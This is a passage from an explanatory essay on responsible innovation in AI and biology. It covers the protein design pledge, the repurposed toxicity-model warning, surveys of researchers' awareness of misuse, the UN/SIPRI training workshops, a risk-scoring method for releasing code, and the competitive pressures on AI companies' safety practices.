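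More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed the pledge on responsible AI in protein design, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design. In *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the institute describes the rules on reporting and on DNA as obligations. But the organisers did not intend to enforce the pledge (GeekWire, 2024), and signatories may carry it out as they see fit. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire that implementation was "the next and most important step".

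A workshop in January 2025 built on the pledge by recommending actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders, published in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Nobody appears to have published a check on whether the signatories have kept their promises. The DNA commitment could feasibly be checked, since laboratories have records of what they buy and from whom. It would be much harder to find out whether a signatory had dropped a dangerous project because of the pledge. The scientists who signed may also have already been more careful than those who didn't.

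### The dispute over unenforced principles

Critics of such pledges argue that principles without enforcement are empty, which was also the "greenwash" worry in the 2018 report. *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*, a commentary on the protein designers' pledge, described it as long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions. The commentary still welcomed the pledge and suggested that it might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations". A critic would object to that too, since an unchecked promise could replace an enforced rule. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, applies the same standard to law, arguing that a regulation without audits or consequences is only a voluntary guideline.

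Defenders can reply that voluntary principles can lead to enforceable rules, because once people in a field agree on good practice, legislators can require it. The protein designers' pledge listed support for mandatory screening policies as one way to carry out its DNA commitment. At least one prominent signatory, David Baker, did not treat the pledge as a substitute for law. In June 2026 he signed an open letter urging Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

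It is less clear that the pledge helped bring about the letter. The DNA industry has had a body promoting voluntary screening since 2009, long before the pledge, and Quartz (2026) reports that the letter's authors consider voluntary compliance insufficient. The heads of the AI companies had not signed the pledge and may have been responding to advances in AI, which now outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

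The industry's voluntary screening probably made the demand for a law more realistic. Many of the largest suppliers already check their orders, so Congress would be extending a working practice to the rest. Executives from two of those suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the letter. Firms that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay for it too. A law would also cover orders from people who would never sign a pledge, including anyone who wanted the DNA for an attack.

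## Teaching AI practitioners about misuse

The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to explain how someone could misuse its technology. The company's researchers had never thought about it. While preparing their talk, they found that software built to help them avoid toxic substances could also help someone look for new ones. They made none of the substances. In March 2022, they published a warning to their field with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and others.

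The researchers partly blamed their education. "We are not trained to consider it," they wrote of misuse, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They asked universities to strengthen ethics training for science students, especially those in computing, so that they would know about misuse from early in their careers. They also wanted funders to ask for broader impact statements, developers to keep more control over published models, and scientists to have a hotline for reporting dangerous work.

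Their experience suggests that some of this teaching could be simple. The researchers already knew enough to see the danger and saw it once somebody asked them to look. A teacher can ask the same question. But Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, replied that good intentions and better training would not be enough. Even the company's work with neurotoxins and Ebola had not led anyone to ask about misuse. Evans argued that whether scientists ask such questions depends heavily on their institutions' culture and on economics and politics.

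### Awareness among researchers and students

In October 2024, Emiel van Miltenburg of Tilburg University surveyed a mailing list of 400 to 500 people who work on software that writes text, and only 23 replied (*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, 2025). They knew that people could use the technology for disinformation, impersonation and scams. They also listed lost jobs, energy use and harm to minority languages, because the survey used "dual use" to mean any unintended harm. Respondents were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not reply, so the survey cannot show how many researchers think about misuse.

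Students need to learn to compare how easily people could misuse different kinds of work and how much harm could result. Two respondents saw little point in the survey. One called it "a ridiculous question" and said that the possible harms of matches or a hammer depend on how creative you want to get. People can misuse almost anything, but a course that taught only this would be useless, because some work is much more dangerous than other work. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) compares an open-source surgical robot with flight software for drones. Someone could hurt people with either, but the drone software is easier to misuse and could do harm on a larger scale.

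Practitioners also need to learn which precautions work against which dangers. One suggestion in the survey was to open-source as much as possible so that others can assess the work, which guards against errors and bias better than against misuse.

A larger survey suggests that students worry about misuse when they see the word. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 people, most of them graduate students in computer science or data science at one private US university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5, and misuse had the highest average, at 4.01. They then rated the risk in ten descriptions of AI systems that did not name any risk, and a public surveillance system scored only 2.90.

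The students with the most technical training showed the largest gap:

| Field of study | Concern about "misuse" | Perceived risk of the surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (48 students) | 4.33 | 2.88 |
| Data science (68 students) | 4.03 | 2.63 |
| Other fields (23 students) | 3.30 | 3.74 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that technical students know about risks in the abstract but underrate them in practice. Their evidence about misuse is weaker than it appears. One table in the paper matches the surveillance question with "ethical implications" and lists no scenario for misuse, while other tables label the same question as misuse. A government that uses a surveillance system as its makers intended is not misusing it, so a student could fear misuse and still give the system a low score. The group from other fields was also small. Researchers could better test awareness of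 misuse by describing a harmless-looking research project and asking students how a criminal could use it.

### The UN and SIPRI programme

The most direct attempt to teach AI practitioners about misuse began in 2023, when the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) started a three-year programme with European Union funding. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* explains that people who work on civilian AI are too often unaware of how others could misuse it and unsure what they can do about it. The programme was meant to give them, and students in particular, the knowledge and means to reduce the risk.

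UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes five workshops the partners held for graduate students and four roundtables they held with professors and other teaching staff. The first student workshop, in Malmö in November 2023, had 24 participants. Workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon in 2024 had 18 each. The partners then invited applications for a fourth workshop, in Brussels, and in May 2025 they brought students, teachers and researchers together in New York.

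The student workshops typically lasted two days. Participants learned how civilian research can create risks to peace and security, how to reduce those risks, and how governments try to control them. In Tallinn and Lisbon they also did red-team and blue-team exercises, in which one team typically plays the attacker and the other the defender. These exercises focus on deliberate harm, unlike most ethics modules in computing degrees.

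At the roundtables, the partners discussed how to bring the subject into ordinary degrees. This matters because the first three workshops reached only 60 students in total. For Brussels, the organisers also selected applicants partly for their motivation, paid the travel costs of those who lived elsewhere and set no work outside the workshop. A compulsory course would have to hold the attention of students who did not want to attend.

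In July 2025 the partners published UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*. It is for individual readers and for teachers who want to add the subject to their courses, and one chapter is a how-to guide.

UNODA and SIPRI do not appear to have published any measure of what participants learned or how they acted afterwards. Students who completed the Brussels workshop could get a UN certificate, but only for participation. Participants were already answering live polls and writing their own risk assessments, so the organisers could easily have tested them by giving them an unfamiliar project to assess at the start and another at the end. They could also have asked participants a year later whether they had held back code or consulted an ethics board.

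It is unclear whether the programme will continue. In June 2026, the newest teaching material on UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* was a report from November 2025. The EU decision that funded the programme also helped fund Righetti and Boulanin's January 2026 paper on robotics.

### How to assess a risky release

In their paper, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, who co-wrote the handbook, and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, set out a three-step method that a teacher could use in class: identify the risk, evaluate it and reduce it. For example, the class could apply the method to the case of a doctoral student who has written software that lets a drone navigate by camera and wants to publish it.

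The student first asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. People could obviously use this software for surveillance or drone strikes. The likelihood depends on how finished the work is and how the student shares it. A tested, well-documented program in a public repository is much easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. To judge the consequences, the student considers who would suffer, how widespread the harm would be and whether it could recur.

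The student then scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the scores. If the result is 9, the highest possible, the student should avoid the risk or reduce it drastically. Righetti and Boulanin also want researchers to weigh the benefits of openness, such as faster scientific progress.

A student whose code could be misused has four options: accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass the problem on by alerting a government or other researchers. To reduce the risk, the student could give the code only to trusted researchers, remove some functions, or release it in stages and watch for misuse. Students who know these options do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

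The scoring needs care because Righetti and Boulanin's grid is inconsistent with the key below it. If the student publishes only a paper on the general idea, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the total to 3. The grid labels this combination a medium risk, but in the key every score from 1 to 3 is a low risk, which may require no action. An unlikely catastrophe always scores 3, so whether anyone takes precautions against it could depend on which label is used.

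The scores are also partly subjective. Righetti and Boulanin recommend that people with different views make the assessment together. Students could practise this in class by scoring the same project separately and then defending their answers.

### Why universities teach so little of this

In the programme's main report, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) found that students and small companies had a "superficial and uneven" understanding of how AI can threaten peace and security. They often lacked the vocabulary to connect their own work to the subject. Boulanin and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from the workshops and interviews. The students had volunteered for a workshop on the subject, so other students may well know less.

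Technical degrees rarely cover the risks of AI misuse or teach students how to assess them. Boulanin and colleagues name four universities that have tried to make ethics and responsible innovation a normal part of teaching: New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology. Three of the four helped with the programme's events, so the list may partly reflect whom the organisers knew. Some teachers have little freedom to follow these examples because a government sets the curriculum or the timetable is already full.

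Even well-taught students enter a profession that does little to reward caution. Universities promote researchers for what they publish, and usually give them no credit for finding a risk or withholding a dangerous detail. A young researcher who spends three months on safeguards may have one fewer paper when applying for a job. Large universities often have review boards that can advise on misuse, but researchers usually have to approach the boards themselves. Professors told Boulanin and colleagues that junior researchers often do not, sometimes when they have a duty to.

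Boulanin and colleagues therefore want universities to consider responsible innovation when they decide on promotions. They also suggest awarding prizes for it and having peer reviewers look for possible harm. These measures would give researchers more to gain from being careful, which a course cannot do. But promotion committees would have to guard against box-ticking, just as funders and conferences must.

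Righetti and Boulanin propose similar changes for robotics, starting with education. They want universities to make responsible research a systematic part of robotics degrees, for much the same reason that Harvard put ethics inside technical courses. They also propose incentives for risk assessment, limits on how people share high-risk material, and red lines for the field.

Robotics is a good place to start this training because any motivated person can make a crude mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts, whereas few groups can build a nuclear or biological weapon. Roboticists can also upload software without any check for dangerous material, while bioRxiv and medRxiv, the servers where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for it. The training would have everyday uses too, since many roboticists will have to work out whether export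 controls apply to their work.

### When competition overrules good judgement

Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the rest. Suppose two companies have each built a program that imitates voices. An engineer at one of them, who has taken an excellent course on misuse, warns that criminals will use the program for fraud and asks for three months to add safeguards. Her manager agrees about the danger but expects the rival to release its program next week. If the company waited, it would lose customers, and criminals could use the rival's program anyway. The rival's manager reasons the same way, so both companies release early, though both might have preferred to wait.

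More teaching would not solve this problem, because nobody in the example is ignorant. A rule requiring both companies to add safeguards would help, since neither would lose customers to the other by obeying it. Boulanin and colleagues want governments to coordinate such rules internationally, so that companies in one country do not lose out to less careful rivals in another.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google, Anthropic and others reportedly hurried out their own models. Many people who worked on safety and risk evaluation reportedly left OpenAI because they disagreed with the company about how much care it was taking. These employees were probably among the best-informed people in the industry about the risks, but knowing the risks did not give them the power to change what the company decided.

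Large AI companies tend to reply that they have the expertise to develop safety measures themselves, and that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help competitors in countries with looser rules. The argument about competitors is as much a reason for international coordination as against regulation. The argument about expertise is stronger, because legislators cannot easily specify a good test for a danger that researchers are still learning to measure. Boulanin and colleagues expect better-trained graduates to help shape and apply regulation, so education and rules may work better together.

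The small companies that Boulanin and colleagues consulted said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they had few resources for risk assessment. They wanted checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. A short guide from a government or trade body may be more useful to them than a university course.

### The people who misuse AI

Teaching developers does not reach most of the people who misuse their products. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread online in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. The candidate lost to a Russia-friendly rival, but whether the recording affected the result is disputed, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it. Another example, from Righetti and Boulanin, is the Islamic State, which has used commercial drones and open-source flight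 software in attacks for years.

Developers can still make these people's work harder. Besides the limits on requests the 2018 report described, companies now filter what a model can produce, check users' identities, watch for suspicious activity and cut off users who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect whether someone has armed one of its robots. Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic told Boulanin and colleagues that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. This is the companies' own account, and they admitted they could not foresee every attempt.

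Employees design these safeguards, and some do it better than others. When OpenAI asked experts to look for dangers in GPT-4, it found that the experts varied in creativity, motivation and ability. With earlier models, the company focused on malware and misleading political content, and did not expect people to use the models for spam about a dubious medical product. Practice at thinking like an attacker might help staff anticipate more of these uses, though nobody seems to have tested whether courses such as the UN workshops improve this skill.

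A large company may need only a few specialists to work on misuse, and it can afford to hire them. A doctoral student who posts drone software in a public repository has no security team and cannot revoke the access of anyone who has already downloaded the code, so the main safeguard is the student's own judgement before posting.
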